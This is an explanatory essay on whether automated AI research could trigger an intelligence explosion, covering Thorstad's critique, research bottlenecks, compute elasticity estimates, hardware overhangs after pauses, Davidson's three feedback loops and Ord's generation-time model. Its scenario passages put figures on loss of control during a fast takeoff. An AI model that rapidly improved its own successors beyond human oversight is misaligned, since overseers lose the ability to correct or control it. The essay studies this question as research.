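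Some evidence suggests that AI systems' research judgment is improving. Anthropic compared Claude's choices in AI research with those of human researchers, and Claude Mythos Preview made the better choice 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 per cent for models released in 2025. An automated system has also produced a paper that passed peer review at a conference workshop, where standards can be lower than at the main conference. Both results concern short decisions or modest projects. GPT-6 Astra still fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

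### Thorstad's objection

The philosopher David Thorstad rejects the idea of an intelligence explosion in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024). He accepts for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence, but disputes the claim that self-improving AI would then go through a long period of accelerating growth and become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people.

Thorstad thinks this claim needs unusually strong evidence because few things grow that way for long. In a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, intelligence doubles in seven and a half months, grows a thousandfold in just under 18 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. Thorstad compares such models to forecasts of world population, which grew at an accelerating rate for much of the twentieth century. A 1960 paper extended the curve and predicted an infinite population by 2026. The population is now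 a little over 8 billion, and its growth has been slowing for decades.

Thorstad next argues that good ideas become harder to find. In the 1950s the drug industry produced more than 40 approved drugs for every billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, and in the 2000s it produced less than one. It also took many more researchers to keep improving computer chips at the same rate. He sees no reason for AI research to be an exception.

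Thorstad also doubts that machines have become more intelligent in proportion to improvements in hardware. Hardware that doubles every two years improves about 33-million-fold in fifty years, and it is hard to say what a 33-million-fold rise in intelligence would mean. Bostrom suggested that each improvement might get easier as the system becomes more capable. According to a *Summary* of the paper on the Effective Altruism Forum, Thorstad replies that successive hardware improvements have added less and less intelligence.

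Forethought's model doesn't mention Thorstad, but it provides a good answer to the argument about ideas. Progress can accelerate even as ideas get harder to find, as long as the research workforce grows faster than the difficulty. For example, chip density doubled nearly five times for each doubling in the number of researchers, which suggests an r of nearly 5. If chips could do all the research on better chips, and nobody had to build factories, these returns would produce an explosion. Drug research supports Thorstad's argument much better, because its returns have been so poor. Estimates for AI software mostly fall between the two, so neither example settles the question.

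His point about duration is harder to answer. The estimates of r come from at most a few decades of data, and they can't show that r would stay above 1 while efficiency improved another millionfold. Forethought argues that human intelligence is unlikely to be near the limit, which gives some reason to expect room for growth but doesn't show that each step would keep getting faster. Assigning a high probability to unlimited or nearly unlimited acceleration would therefore require much better evidence than anyone has now.

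Thorstad argues against expecting a machine that exceeds people by as much as people exceed mice. He treats weaker claims about economic growth separately and says they deserve serious consideration. Much less growth would be enough to compress years of AI progress into months. In the calculation by Chan and colleagues, progress becomes ten times as fast after eight or nine doublings of efficiency, and it could slow down again soon afterwards. Someone could therefore accept nearly all of Thorstad's argument and still expect automated research to bring several years of progress in one year.

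## What could hold back automated research

The calculation in which progress becomes ten times as fast within a year and a half assumes that AI does all AI research and never has to wait for chips or results. In a real laboratory, people may still have to do some of the work, experiments need chips, and a training run takes months. Any of these could slow research no matter how many AI researchers the laboratory can run.

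### Tasks that stay human

Suppose AI takes over a share p of research work and does it s times as fast as people did, while people do the rest at the old speed. Research as a whole then speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Computer scientists use Amdahl's law to work out how much a program gains from extra processors. Duraisamy (2025) applies it to science in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*. If AI does 40 per cent of the work 90 times as fast, the total speed-up is only 1.65 times, because the other 60 per cent takes as long as before. Infinitely fast AI would raise it to 1.67.

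| Share of work AI does | Speed-up if AI is 10 times as fast | 1,000 times as fast | Infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.82 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 51% | 1.85 | 2.04 | 2.04 |
| 98% | 8.5 | 48 | 50 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |

If AI is very fast, raising the automated share of research from 50 to 51 per cent hardly changes the pace, while raising it from 98 to 99 per cent doubles it. Automation could therefore advance steadily for years with modest results and then speed up research enormously. Anthropic says that Claude led 26 per cent of its research work in August 2026, which by the same reasoning could raise the pace by at most 35 per cent. The 1.7-fold gain that Lifland and colleagues calculate for the company is larger, presumably because AI also helps with the work that people lead.

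The formula assumes that research needs every task in a fixed proportion, but researchers can often get by with less of a scarce task. If people have to approve every experiment, for example, AI systems can prepare fewer and better ones. *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Jones, 2025) treats the strength of bottlenecks as a separate factor from the share of tasks that AI performs and its productivity at them.

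Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, allows for this with an elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. With unlimited AI labour, the highest possible speed-up is

(1 − p)^(−1/(1 − σ))

At σ = 0, this equals Amdahl's limit. At Tadepalli's central value of 0.61, the limit rises from 2 to about 6 when AI does half the tasks, and from 10 to about 370 when it does 90 per cent. The value comes from a model of automation across the whole economy, so it is a weak guide to automation inside an AI laboratory.

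Tadepalli also estimates how fast the human share is shrinking, by combining METR's time horizons with the lengths of the tasks in METR's test suite. The estimate implies that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 per cent of the work people still do. If people now had to do half of all research work, three doublings would cut their share to 20, then 8, then 3 per cent. Those three doublings would take a year at one every four months. If compute stopped growing, they would take about two years, because better software accounts for a little under half of the growth in horizons.

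This is more than three times as fast as the model requires for self-sustaining acceleration. The model also requires efficiency to improve, so that the same chips can run more and more AI researchers. Otherwise, AI that can do additional tasks only spreads the chips more thinly. The central estimate for efficiency is just 7 per cent above the threshold. Both requirements hold in 49 per cent of Tadepalli's simulations, though according to the paper this isn't the probability of an intelligence explosion. The more robust result is that efficiency is the weaker of the two in 80 per cent of the simulations.

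The estimate for human tasks is probably too optimistic, because length is only part of what makes a task hard. An experienced researcher may choose a direction in an hour, but METR's tests suggest that models lag most in judgment. If 5 per cent of research work depended on such choices, Amdahl's law would limit the speed-up to 20-fold, however long the tasks models could complete.

Laboratories could largely settle whether some research tasks are resisting automation by recording which work people do and which AI does. Anthropic has already divided its model research into 378 kinds of task, weighted them by staff time and rated how automated each one is, but it has published only the totals. The ratings for individual tasks over time would show whether some have stopped becoming more automated.

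### Compute for experiments

In October 2025, Epoch AI compared OpenAI's reported spending on compute with the estimated cost of training the models it released. Epoch AI estimates that only about $500 million of the roughly $5 billion spent on research and development in 2024, or 10 per cent, went to final training runs. The rest paid for experiments in a broad sense, including tests at different scales, synthetic data and basic research. Cunningham and colleagues cite similar ratios for Chinese companies.

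If a laboratory suddenly had a thousand times as many researchers, they would have to share the same chips. Economists call two inputs substitutes if plenty of one can make up for a shortage of the other (an elasticity of substitution above 1), and complements if it can't (an elasticity below 1). The table below shows what happens when research labour grows a thousandfold and compute stays fixed, in a standard formula that gives both inputs equal weight.

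| Elasticity of substitution | Growth in research effort | Most that any amount of labour could achieve |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 266-fold | no limit |
| 1 | 32-fold | no limit |
| 0.9 | 17-fold | 512-fold |
| 0.5 | 2-fold | 2-fold |

Any value below 1 limits how much progress can speed up, but at 0.9 it could still speed up a great deal before reaching that limit. So it matters how far below 1 the true value is.

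There are plausible arguments both for and against the view that limited compute would hold back automated research. More research labour can go into designing experiments carefully and choosing the most informative ones, which saves compute. But researchers eventually have to test their ideas, and thinking harder about an idea doesn't reduce the compute needed to test it.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure the elasticity from the choices OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek made between 2014 and 2024, when compute became much cheaper relative to salaries. If the elasticity is 2, a 1 per cent fall in that relative price should lead a laboratory to use 2 per cent more compute per employee. They had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year.

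Their two specifications give opposite results. The first treats compute itself as the input, and the second uses the number of experiments a laboratory could run at close to the size of its largest models. Chip time became cheaper, but the models grew so much that a full-scale experiment became more expensive.

| Data | Elasticity, compute as input | Elasticity, full-scale experiments as input |
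|---|---|---|
| All observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |

The main estimate of the elasticity is −0.10, which is impossible in the model but statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments. Whitfill and Wu describe the results as qualitatively similar in every variation they tried. That description seems too generous for the first specification, because 0.89 is on the other side of the dividing line.

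They urge caution because the data cover only four companies and they had to estimate many of the salaries. They also couldn't observe research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. Epoch AI's estimate implies that research compute was nine times the compute of the final runs. A constant error wouldn't affect the results, but a ratio that changed over time could make both estimates wrong. The second estimate is especially vulnerable, because a constant ratio means that the number of full-scale experiments a laboratory could run never changed.

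The ratio probably does change. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't*, OpenAI's spending on research compute was projected to grow from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, while the final training run for its new flagship model got smaller. A laboratory can therefore run more experiments by limiting the size of its models. It can also buy more chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* reports that OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. A shortage of experimental compute would then limit research to the growth rate of compute, but would not stop it.

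Better evidence would come from giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute and comparing their progress. Cunningham and colleagues suggest replacing some of the people with AI agents to reduce the cost. An even cheaper option is for laboratories to ask their managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

### Small experiments and large models

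The key difference between the two specifications is whether experiments have to grow along with the largest models. If they do, better algorithms alone don't remove the bottleneck, because they reduce the compute needed for experiments and for final training runs by the same proportion.

If a lab can learn what it needs from training runs a thousandth of full size, it can do a thousand times as many with the same compute. Whitfill and Wu point out that a fixed gain like this doesn't change whether progress keeps accelerating. To change that, the lab would have to keep getting better at predicting full-size results from small runs, so that runs a ten-thousandth of full size were eventually enough, and then even smaller ones.

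Researchers already extrapolate from small training runs to much larger ones. DeepMind trained many smaller models to find its rule for balancing model size against the amount of training text. Runs at several sizes can also reveal what a single small run would miss, as when Gundlach and colleagues compared transformers with LSTMs, although their extrapolation was rough.

Researchers can't test some methods, such as reinforcement learning for reasoning, on very small models. Small experiments are therefore likely to work well for gradual improvements to pretraining and less well for methods that must start from a capable model.

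Chan and colleagues think more research could improve extrapolation, but say that answering the question requires more data. The laboratories have that data, since for each change they adopted, they know both the results predicted from small tests and the actual results of the large run. They could publish how the prediction errors grow with the difference in scale without revealing the changes.

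### Training time

A frontier training run can take three months or more. Chan and colleagues calculate that the third doubling of software quality would take only 2.6 months, so from then on a model would be out of date before its training ended. If progress were ten times faster than today, a three-month run would span two and a half years of progress at the current rate. The older model would still be doing the research during that run, which would weaken the feedback loop.

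Laboratories could respond by making runs shorter. Cutting a run from twelve weeks to three on the same chips quarters the compute, which lowers the model's score by about nine ECI points, using the estimate of 4.5 points per doubling. Gaining nine points takes seven months today, so saving nine weeks isn't worth it. If progress were ten times faster, gaining them would take about three weeks, and the shorter run would be better. The wait for each run should therefore shrink as progress speeds up, though each model would be less capable than a full run could have made it.

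Developers can also keep improving a finished model with further training, or write software that runs more copies of it on the same chips. More efficient training would let them reach a given capability sooner. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far these methods can go, and that there is no direct evidence on how much slow processes would hold back progress. Laboratories could provide such evidence by recording when they find each improvement, when it reaches the models their researchers use, and how much of the delay comes from training.

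### Dividing research among many workers

Ten million AI researchers could explore many ideas at once, but some steps depend on the results of earlier ones. This limit is mostly missing from the usual equations, in which doubling the number of researchers raises the rate of discovery by the same percentage whether a laboratory has a thousand researchers or a billion.

In July 2026 the economist Philip Trammell published *The Bounded Parallelizability of R&D*, which models a limit on how far researchers can divide the work. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* explains that in the conventional model, past growth rates are enough to forecast whether automated research would lead to an explosion, but that with this limit, forecasters have to estimate another parameter as well.

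A simple formula, chosen here only as an illustration, shows why history may say little about this limit. Suppose N researchers work at a pace of

N × M / (N + M)

where M is the ceiling, say 10,000. Going from 100 researchers to 1,000 raises the pace 9.2-fold, so anyone looking at the data would conclude that ten times the researchers bring nearly ten times the progress. Going from 1,000 to 10 million raises it only 11-fold.

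AI could raise the limit on research speed by thinking faster than people. Suppose a project has 20 experiments, each of which depends on the last and takes a day to plan and a day to run. Instant planning would cut the project from 40 days to 20, and only faster experiments could shorten it further.

Researchers could also start the next experiments before they know the result of the current one. If each experiment has two possible outcomes, running a follow-up for every outcome over five steps takes 31 experiments instead of five. This saves time but uses about six times as much compute, which is a poor tradeoff if compute is already scarce.

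Parallel work seems certain to have a limit on how much it can speed up research, but nobody knows whether that limit is three times today's speed or a thousand times. METR's agents soon ran out of improvements to NanoGPT, which is a weak sign of a low limit. A laboratory could test this by giving the same research problem to groups of 10, 100 and 1,000 agents, with the same compute for experiments, and measuring how long each group takes.

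### Temporary spurts

AI will probably be better at improving some parts of model training than others. Cunningham and colleagues show how this can produce a short burst of growth. Suppose training involves two processes that each use half the compute, and AI can improve only the second.

| Efficiency of the second process | Overall efficiency |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 1.82 |
| 100 | 1.98 |
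| Unlimited | 2.00 |

The first tenfold improvement raises overall efficiency by 82 per cent, and the next by only 9 per cent. Progress could meet the condition for self-sustaining acceleration during the spurt and then fail it a few months later. A process already close to its physical limit would produce the same pattern.

The spurt would continue if AI also learned to improve the first process. Cunningham and colleagues expect the largest early gains where results are easy to check, such as making models run faster, and smaller gains in designing new architectures. Telling a spurt from lasting acceleration would require laboratories to report which kinds of algorithm AI is improving. A rapid rise in overall efficiency would be less impressive if nearly all of it came from faster code.

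### Acceleration in narrow skills

AI research doesn't require every human ability, so an AI system could become superhuman at improving algorithms while remaining a mediocre manager or biologist. Cunningham and colleagues model this by separating the narrow capabilities that help AI research from the broad ones that matter to the rest of the economy. Only the narrow ones have to improve for the feedback loop to continue.

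They think acceleration in narrow skills is more likely in the near term. It would probably extend to other work that computers can check, including much of mathematics and programming. Broad capabilities could lag if they depend on data that better algorithms don't provide. In that case, an intelligence explosion in AI research could begin well before human-level AI and might not lead to it quickly.

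A system used only to raise benchmark scores might also find ways for AI to learn from far fewer examples or to keep learning after release, and either discovery would help in almost every field. But finding such methods may take the judgment that narrow systems lack. In that case, automated research would improve existing methods until the gains ran out.

Neither possibility has much evidence yet. The ECI can't distinguish them well, because most benchmarks use tasks that are easy to check. Laboratories could track two scores for each new model, one for its contribution to AI research and one for work in unrelated occupations that experts grade without knowing who did it. If the first score began rising faster while the second kept its old pace for several generations of models, the acceleration would be narrow.

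## How delays and accelerations change the takeoff

A factor that delays human-level AI can speed up the takeoff, because once the delay ends, developers can use everything that accumulated during it. The size of this effect depends mainly on which requirement for human-level AI is met last.

### Software-limited and hardware-limited takeoff

*Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg, 2010) starts from a forecast by several AI researchers. They expected computers more powerful than the brain to become cheap within several decades and suitable software to follow, probably within two more decades, so human-level AI would probably exist before 2060. Critics mostly disputed the prediction about software, because people could have fast enough computers and still not know how to program them.

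Sandberg partly agrees with the critics in *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), his own summary of the argument. Hardware had improved about a billionfold since 1970 and the number of people in computer science had grown 20-fold, but machines had not become more intelligent at anything like that rate. He suggests that progress may depend on rare insights and on experiments that have to wait for earlier results. If so, 10,000 people working for one year probably can't match 1,000 working for ten.

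If hardware is the last thing needed for human-level AI, the takeoff is hardware-limited. The first such AI appears as soon as a large project can afford a computer that runs it, leaving little computing power for more copies. At first, the number of copies can grow only as fast as the supply of chips.

A takeoff is software-limited if software is the last requirement for human-level AI to be met. Hardware passed the necessary level years earlier and kept improving, so there is a hardware overhang. Suppose the world's AI chips could run exactly one human-level system in 2030 and their total computing power doubles every nine months. If the software is ready in 2030, developers have to wait nine months to run a second copy. If it isn't ready until 2036, they can run 256 copies on the first day.

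Extra hardware could also make AI systems faster. Salamon (2011) points out that software can move to faster hardware, while a human brain runs at a fixed rate. If the work divides well among chips, hardware that could run 256 copies of a system at human speed could instead run 16 copies at 16 times human speed. The faster copies would be more useful when each step of a project depends on the one before.

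Sandberg concludes that optimists about software should expect an early and fairly gradual takeoff, while pessimists should expect a late and sharp one. He finds it hard to argue coherently for a late but smooth takeoff. His conclusion seems too strong, because chip production could stop growing long before the missing software idea arrives, and poor returns to further research could keep the takeoff slow even with plenty of chips.

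The contrast between the two cases is also weaker with modern AI. Training a language model takes far more compute than running one copy, so a laboratory with barely enough chips to train a human-level system could run a great many copies of it. So even a hardware-limited takeoff could start fast, though it would still depend on chip production later.

An overhang today would also differ from the one Shulman and Sandberg had in mind. Developers already use nearly all the AI chips they can get, so few chips would sit idle while an idea needed for human-level AI was missing. Most would be running weaker models for customers. Developers could switch these chips to the new system within days, but they would lose revenue.

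### Bostrom's ratio

Nick Bostrom expressed the speed of a takeoff as a ratio in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort that people and machines put into improving a system. Recalcitrance is how much effort each further improvement takes. A hardware overhang raises optimisation power, because developers can run many AI researchers at once. It also lowers recalcitrance for a while, since giving a system more chips is an easy way to improve it. But if researchers spent the delay finding all the easy algorithms, recalcitrance would be higher when the takeoff began.

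In these terms, Bostrom's suggestion that improvements might get easier means that recalcitrance falls. According to the *Summary* of Thorstad's paper, he reasons from a doubling of intelligence every 18 months. If a constant amount of effort produced that growth, each unit of effort brought a larger gain than the last, so recalcitrance fell in proportion to 1/I, where I is intelligence. Now suppose the AI takes over the work and its effort is proportional to I. Leaving out constants, the ratio becomes

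dI/dt = I / (1/I) = I²

which reaches infinity in finite time. The weak point is the assumption of constant effort, since the number of researchers and the money behind them grew enormously. If effort grew as fast as intelligence did, recalcitrance was constant and the same calculation gives only exponential growth, dI/dt = I.

### A two-year halt in research

Suppose every developer stops AI research for two years but keeps serving customers, and the world's installed compute keeps growing 3.3-fold a year. When research restarts, there is about 11 times as much hardware (3.3 × 3.3), or about six times as much if compute grows at the more recent rate of 2.5-fold a year. Human-level AI arrives later, but the researchers who build it can train larger models and run many more copies. A six-week pause like those of 2026 adds only about 15 per cent to the hardware, even at the higher growth rate.

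*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models this effect. As in Gan's paper on risk ceilings, the takeoff runs from automated software engineering to AI that surpasses top experts, and lasts 18 months at full speed. Compute quadruples each year, and better models make research with the same compute ten times as fast by the end as at the start.

If the leading country pauses for 36 months at the start, it finishes in month 39.6, so the takeoff after the pause lasts only 3.6 months. Gan's equations give the following results for shorter pauses.

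| Length of pause | Takeoff after the restart | Delay in reaching the end |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18 months | None |
| 12 months | 11.2 months | 5.2 months |
| 24 months | 6.5 months | 12.5 months |
| 36 months | 3.6 months | 21.6 months |

A two-year pause therefore delays the final milestone by only about a year and leaves people with roughly a third of the original time to react once the takeoff begins.

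The growing stock of chips also makes an agreement between rivals harder to keep. In Gan's model, a follower six months behind would need 12 months to catch up with a leader that had stopped, because there would be less and less left to copy. If both countries pause, a follower that secretly restarts after one year needs 8.6 months to catch up, and one that restarts after two years needs 5.7 months, because it has more chips with which to improve the same models.

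Inspectors therefore have less and less time to detect cheating. Under Gan's assumed costs and benefits, the monitoring needed to deter cheating becomes too expensive for the two countries after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring keeps the agreement workable until month 31.8. He chose these costs and benefits for illustration, so the exact dates mean little, but compute growth alone is enough to shrink the time to respond.

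### Chip investment and safety work during a pause

In the model, companies keep buying chips at the old rate whatever happens to research. Gan acknowledges that a slowdown could change their incentives to invest. Investors pay for data centres largely because they expect better AI, and a long halt would disappoint them. If installed compute grew only 1.5-fold a year during a two-year halt, it would end at 2.25 times its starting level instead of 11 times.

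A pause of a few months would affect the supply of chips much less, because companies order chips and build data centres years ahead. The objection is therefore strongest for the long pauses that would otherwise create the largest overhang. Governments could also limit chip production as part of the agreement, but that would be harder to negotiate because many buyers want chips for the AI services they already use.

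Researchers could also use a delay for safety work. In Gan's scenario, the probability of a catastrophic failure or a loss of control over AI is 80 per cent if both countries race at full speed. A 12-month pause by the leader lowers this to 71 per cent if the leader uses all its compute to serve customers, and to 29 per cent if it moves the compute freed from capability research to safety research. In this model, a fast takeoff after a year of safety work is much less dangerous than a slower one without it.

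That result, like Gan's risk ceilings, depends on how productive safety research is, which no one has measured. Gan also assumes that the first country to finish ends the danger from the other's AI. Without this assumption, the probabilities are 99 per cent for the race, 96 per cent for the pause with all compute serving customers and 94 per cent for the pause with safety research.

Developers don't have to use an overhang for speed. In the paper on risk ceilings, Gan calculates that a laboratory starting a year late could follow its original schedule with one-eighth of its compute on capability research instead of half, which would free three-eighths for safety work. But a laboratory that expected a rival to use all its chips for speed would be under pressure to do the same. An overhang makes a fast takeoff possible, and the rules in force at the restart would largely determine whether it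 happened.

### The three explosions

The stock of chips is fixed only during a very short takeoff. In a longer one, AI could also design better chips and help build more of them. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, describe three feedback loops. In the software loop, AI improves algorithms, data and the programs around a model. In the chip technology loop, it does the research that companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML do now. In the chip production loop, AI and robots build and run the factories, and also mine and transport the raw materials.

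They expect AI to automate these kinds of work in that order, because software is entirely virtual and factories require robots. Earlier loops would continue as later ones started, so there are three possible explosions.

| Explosion | Loops involved | Longest wait in the newest loop | Chance that progress accelerates | Possible growth in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Software | Months to train a model | 50% | 10^12-fold |
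| AI-technology | Software and chip technology | Many months to make new chips | 75% | 10^18-fold |
| Full-stack | All three | Years to build new factories | 90% | 10^23-fold |

The percentages assume that AI has already automated the work, and they leave out regulation and conflict. Davidson and colleagues call them very rough. The more likely explosions are also less sudden. If robots could build everything needed to make more robots, doubling their number would double their output, provided they had the materials. Any improvement in the robots would then make growth accelerate. But at first, a factory would still take a long time to build.

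Each loop has a different limit. For software, they assume that training the first AI as capable as a top human takes 10^29 FLOP, while a person learns with about 10^24. Matching human learning efficiency would therefore be a 100,000-fold gain, and they guess that a further ten-million-fold gain is possible. They equate the total gain of 10^12 with four jumps the size of the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. A software explosion might stop much earlier for lack of experimental compute or suitable data.

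The present kind of chip could improve about 100-fold. The total improvement could reach about a millionfold if engineers approach Landauer's limit, the least energy an ordinary computer can physically use to erase a bit. This would require very different chip designs, and TSMC or its competitors would have to install new equipment to make them. Manufacturing would therefore delay the AI-technology explosion even if AI did all the research in an afternoon.

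Energy sets the limit on chip production. Davidson and colleagues estimate that Earth-based power could support about 100,000 times as many chips, and that capturing all the energy the sun emits would raise that by another factor of a billion. At constant efficiency, running 100,000 times as many chips as existed at the end of 2025 would take over a million gigawatts, about 50 times humanity's current total energy use. This may be physically possible, but mining, land and public opposition would probably limit growth long before that point.

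An explosion could also stall and resume. Davidson and colleagues describe a bumpy scenario in which software improves about a thousandfold very quickly. Progress then slows until better chips and more factories restart the acceleration. In their gradual scenario, AI progress begins at about the pace of 2020 to 2024 and accelerates only as AI-built factories start producing. In their rapid scenario, software improves at least a millionfold within months, and the resulting AI finds ways to build factories faster, so progress never noticeably slows.

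### Loops that accelerate only together

The feedback loops in software and chips can together accelerate AI progress even if neither could alone. The amount of work that AI researchers can do is roughly the number and quality of chips times the efficiency of the software. Suppose each doubling of cumulative research effort brings 0.6 doublings of software efficiency (r = 0.6). With software improvements alone, progress would slow down. If each doubling of chip research effort also brings 0.6 doublings of chip performance, the capacity for AI research grows by 1.2 doublings, and the next doubling comes sooner than the last.

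Tom Davidson, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek study combinations of this kind in a 2026 working paper, *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* According to Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, they assume that AI can do research as well as a person and measure its progress by computational efficiency. Measuring efficiency avoids having to measure intelligence, but Ord notes that it makes the result an explosion of labour, with more and more workers of the same ability. He regards this result as a lower bound, because AI could also make its successors smarter.

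The example with two loops leaves out how long each loop takes. A software improvement can help researchers within weeks, while a better chip may take a year to arrive in large numbers. If the loops exceed the threshold only when combined, progress can't accelerate much within a year. So someone can expect an intelligence explosion eventually and still doubt that one could happen within months.

### How long a takeoff might last

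Bostrom defined a fast takeoff as a transition from human-level intelligence to superintelligence within minutes, hours or days. Davidson and colleagues consider this very unlikely, because compute is limited and a new AI model takes about three months to train. They report that even with very aggressive inputs, a model of takeoff speeds gives a takeoff lasting months.

Davidson published that model in 2023. It is compute-centric, treating capability as a function of effective compute and estimating how quickly investment, better chips and better algorithms increase that compute. In the model, AI gradually takes over more of the research as effective compute grows. Davidson defined takeoff as the period between AI that could do 20 per cent of all cognitive tasks and AI that could do all of them, and thought there was an even chance that it would take less than three years.

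The length of the takeoff can be calculated in much the same way as the arrival date. If the second milestone needs 10,000 times the effective compute of the first, and effective compute grows 13.5-fold a year, the takeoff lasts 3.5 years. If AI doubles the pace throughout, it lasts 1.8 years. The length depends as much on the compute gap between the milestones as on the pace, and nobody can measure that gap before AI reaches both milestones.

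Gan also cites the AI Futures Project's published forecasts for the stretch that the group puts at 18 months. Their medians range from 9 to 18 months, but they also include a one-in-ten chance that it takes more than 3.6 years in the shortest forecast and more than 15.5 years in the longest. A central estimate of 18 months is therefore compatible with a substantial chance of a slow takeoff.

Progress may also be very uneven within those months. In Gan's full-speed scenario, AI takes 15 months to get halfway along his capability scale and only three to cover the rest. Three-quarters of the total risk falls in the second half of the scale. These figures follow from assumptions he chose, but any model in which AI greatly speeds up its own research has a similar pattern of slow progress followed by fast progress. An observer a year into such a takeoff might well conclude that it would be slow.

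AI researchers in general are divided. Grace and colleagues asked them about the argument that automated research could make technological progress more than ten times as fast within five years. In each of three surveys since 2016, the median respondent put the chance that this argument is broadly correct at 41 to 60 per cent. Across all the questions on the subject, the median respondent didn't expect a rapid acceleration but thought it quite possible. Sarma and colleagues note that people with similar training and the same data often disagree about timelines, so more measurements may not settle the dispute soon.

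### Ord's generation time

Most equations for an intelligence explosion treat improvement as continuous. Ord points out that real feedback comes in steps, because each AI system has to help build the next one before that one can contribute. He calls the length of a step the generation time, which may be months for pretraining and decades for a successor to extreme-ultraviolet lithography.

A delay between generations changes what the equations predict. If each generation takes three months and a system with ability A produces a successor with ability A + A², ability rises from 1 to 2, 6, 42 and then 1,806 within a year, but it is finite at every date. Under the continuous version of the same rule, dA/dt = A² with time counted in generations, ability reaches infinity after three months.

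Ord proves that in a stepwise model, ability becomes infinite in finite time only if two conditions hold. Generation times must shrink so fast that infinitely many generations fit into a finite period, and ability must grow without limit over those generations. For example, if the first generation takes three months and each later one takes half as long as the last, infinitely many fit into six months. Ability would then become infinite even if each generation added only 1 to it. If generations never get shorter than some minimum, ability stays finite at any finite time, however large the finite improvement per generation.

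Generations probably have a minimum length, so Ord expects that growth could be faster than exponential for a while but not infinite. He describes a plausible sequence in which progress begins at the exponential pace of human research, then speeds up as AI takes over the research and generations get shorter. Once generations reach their minimum length, growth becomes exponential again at a much higher rate, then levels off near some limit.

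For example, suppose each generation doubles ability, the first takes six months and each later one takes 20 per cent less time than the one before. If generations could keep getting shorter without limit, ability would become infinite after 30 months. If no generation could take less than one month, they would reach that limit after about 25 months, and ability would then double every month. The acceleration during the first 25 months would be the same in both cases.

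Outsiders therefore can't confirm or rule out an explosion from a short period of data. Growth of 10 per cent in one month, 20 in the next and 30 in the one after is faster than exponential, but it would never reach infinity if that pattern continued. Ord still counts measured returns above the threshold as limited evidence for an explosion. He suggests that governments require labs to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and for reinforcement learning with checkable answers.

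Lengthening the time between model generations could also slow a takeoff without delaying human-level AI much. Amodei's proposed waiting period before a new model may do AI research would set a minimum length for each generation. If training takes 90 days and the wait takes another 90, each generation lasts six months. Laboratories could still improve the software around an approved model, and each round of improvement may take seconds. Ord expects these gains to run out quickly if the model itself doesn't change.

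An overhang has the opposite effect. With 11 times as much hardware, a 90-day training run could take about eight days if the computation divides well among the chips. A late breakthrough could shorten each generation as well as increase the number of AI researchers. The extra hardware would not shorten experiments with a fixed duration or the construction of factories.

Ord's argument gives little reassurance about safety. If AI made research ten times as fast, with no further acceleration, ten years of progress would still happen in one. Governments would have as little time to react as in many scenarios that people call explosions.

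### Effects on arrival and takeoff

A lasting shortage of chips or electricity has the clearest effect, because it slows both progress toward human-level AI and the growth that follows. A fall in investment probably does the same, unless it ends just before human-level AI arrives and leaves many cheap chips on the market.

Better algorithms bring human-level AI sooner, when fewer chips exist, which should make the takeoff slower. But they also reduce the compute each AI system needs, so developers can run more copies on the chips they have. Nobody has measured which effect is larger. The effect of a data shortage is also uncertain, because it is unclear whether AI systems could produce the missing data quickly.

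AI that already helps with research will almost certainly bring human-level AI sooner, but it could make the takeoff either slower or faster. It may use up the easiest improvements beforehand, so that full automation adds less than expected. Or progress may already be accelerating when AI reaches human level, with each generation taking less time than the last.

The ratings below are judgments about the direction of each effect when other factors stay the same. They don't refer to its size.

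| Change | Arrival of human-level AI | Confidence | Takeoff | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting shortage of chips, memory or electricity | Later | High | Slower | Medium |
| Fall in AI investment | Later | High | Slower | Medium |
| Shortage of training data | Later | Medium | Faster if AI can produce the data, otherwise slower | Low |
| Steady improvement in algorithms | Sooner | High | Probably slower, because fewer chips exist by then | Low |
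| Late discovery of a necessary breakthrough | Later | High | Faster | Medium |
| Theory without an efficient method, such as AIXI | Hardly any effect | Medium | Hardly any effect | Medium |
| Halt in AI research while chip production grows | Later | High | Faster | Medium |
| Pause that also limits chip production | Later | High | No faster, possibly slower | Medium |
| Waiting period before new models may do AI research | Slightly later | Medium | Slower | Medium |
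| Race between companies or countries | Sooner | Medium | Faster | Low |
| War that stops chip production in Taiwan | Later | High | Slower | Medium |
| AI that speeds up AI research before human level | Sooner | High | Unclear | Low |
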